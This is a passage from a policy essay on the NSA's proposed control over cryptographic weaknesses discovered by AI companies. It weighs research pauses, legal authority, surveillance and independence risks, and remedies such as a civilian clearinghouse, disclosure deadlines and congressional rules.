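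*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination with the security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings, but it distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the discovery itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and Goldwasser sees no way to contain mathematics within one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser is an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most academic cryptographers have made the same argument for decades.

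Her argument is stronger for the newer codes, because the NSA is telling the country to move to them as fast as it can, and a broad pause would stop some of the best available testers from checking them. Many of these codes depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain problems appear to be very hard to solve. On November 30 Anthropic published new results on lattices, including a quantum attack that Goldwasser says would need "astronomical" resources to threaten today's systems. Those results are unrelated to the secret findings.

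Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts also thought controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those figures overstate the loss somewhat, since Anthropic's models kept improving in the meantime and could catch up quickly once the work resumed. Still, two American companies separately found weaknesses within a short time, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones, and a third company in another country could presumably find weaknesses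 too.

A short pause while officials prepare a warning is therefore easy to defend. An open-ended one is much harder, because it helps only if the secret is more likely to be stolen from American companies than discovered independently, and that becomes less true each month.

#### Whose decision is it?

Democracy Now! notes that it is unclear what legal authority the NSA has to impose restrictions. The agency's binding powers cover national security systems, which don't include a private company's research. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography, and the government largely failed when it tried to restrict strong encryption programs in the 1990s. A clearance requirement for pure mathematics research would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects even computer source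 code.

A gentler precedent dates from 1981, when, after several quarrels between the NSA and academics, a committee of scholars and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did so for several years, and the agency could request changes but not require them. An AI company is less free to refuse than a professor was. Anthropic, for example, had already faced the Commerce Department's export controls and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in 2026, so it may feel obliged to comply with a request from another part of the same government.

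### Surveillance and capture

Privacy advocates worry about what else the NSA could get from a close partnership. A specialist who searches a company's systems for spies may come across its customers' conversations. Many of those customers are foreigners abroad, whom the NSA can lawfully spy on. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a partnership to spy on a company's customers, but outsiders can't see what the agreements forbid.

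*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, criticizes NSPM-11, the memorandum on which the partnerships are based. Its Biden-era predecessor came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI and required extra checks on others. NSPM-11 has no such framework, and it refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. EPIC mostly objects to how the government uses AI, but its criticism also applies to the partnerships, because companies deciding what to share can find little public text on what the agency may do with their information.

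The companies' independence is also at risk. They want warnings, contracts and approval for their models from the government, so they have reasons to give the NSA more than it could demand. The proposed first look at findings would compromise their independence most. If the NSA saw every new way of breaking a code before anyone else, the companies would in effect be doing research for its intelligence side, even if they didn't intend to. One of Reuters' two sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. The companies employ many foreign cryptographers, and some would presumably leave.

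### Possible remedies

One remedy is for companies to report findings to a civilian body, with the NSA as an adviser. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, already works roughly like this. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle but expected it to help organizations decide what to fix first.

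A civilian body can fail, as NIST did when it approved the Dual_EC generator because it relied on the NSA's expertise. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers told it to hire more cryptographers of its own. But an intermediary can be useful without matching the NSA's skill. It would know what a company reported and when, so the NSA could no longer keep a finding for five years without another agency noticing. According to VandeHei, the companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress in 2026. That is a start, although CAISI is now too weak to insist on anything.

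The government could also publish rules for how it uses what companies share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which may have lapsed since September, limits the government's use of shared threat information mainly to cybersecurity and certain serious crimes. A flat ban on using a company's findings for espionage would be the clearest rule but the hardest to enforce, because a codebreaker can't forget a method after reading it, and nobody outside would see it being used. A deadline for reporting a weakness to those who can fix it would be easier to check. The government might have 90 days, for example, and an official outside the intelligence agencies would have to approve any extension. The same rules should close the exception for confidentiality agreements, so that findings from AI companies always reach the review board.

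Only Congress can make such rules outlast a president. The disclosure process is still a White House policy, and a 2017 bill to put it into law, with Homeland Security as chair, never passed. The intelligence committees can already question the NSA in secret about its requests to the companies, and could start with whether it requested the pause and under what authority. Their members also value the intelligence that secret flaws produce, so they are not neutral judges. Publishing three figures each year would help, and would reveal very little to foreign spies: how many weaknesses AI companies reported to the NSA, how many of those it passed on for repair, and how long that took.
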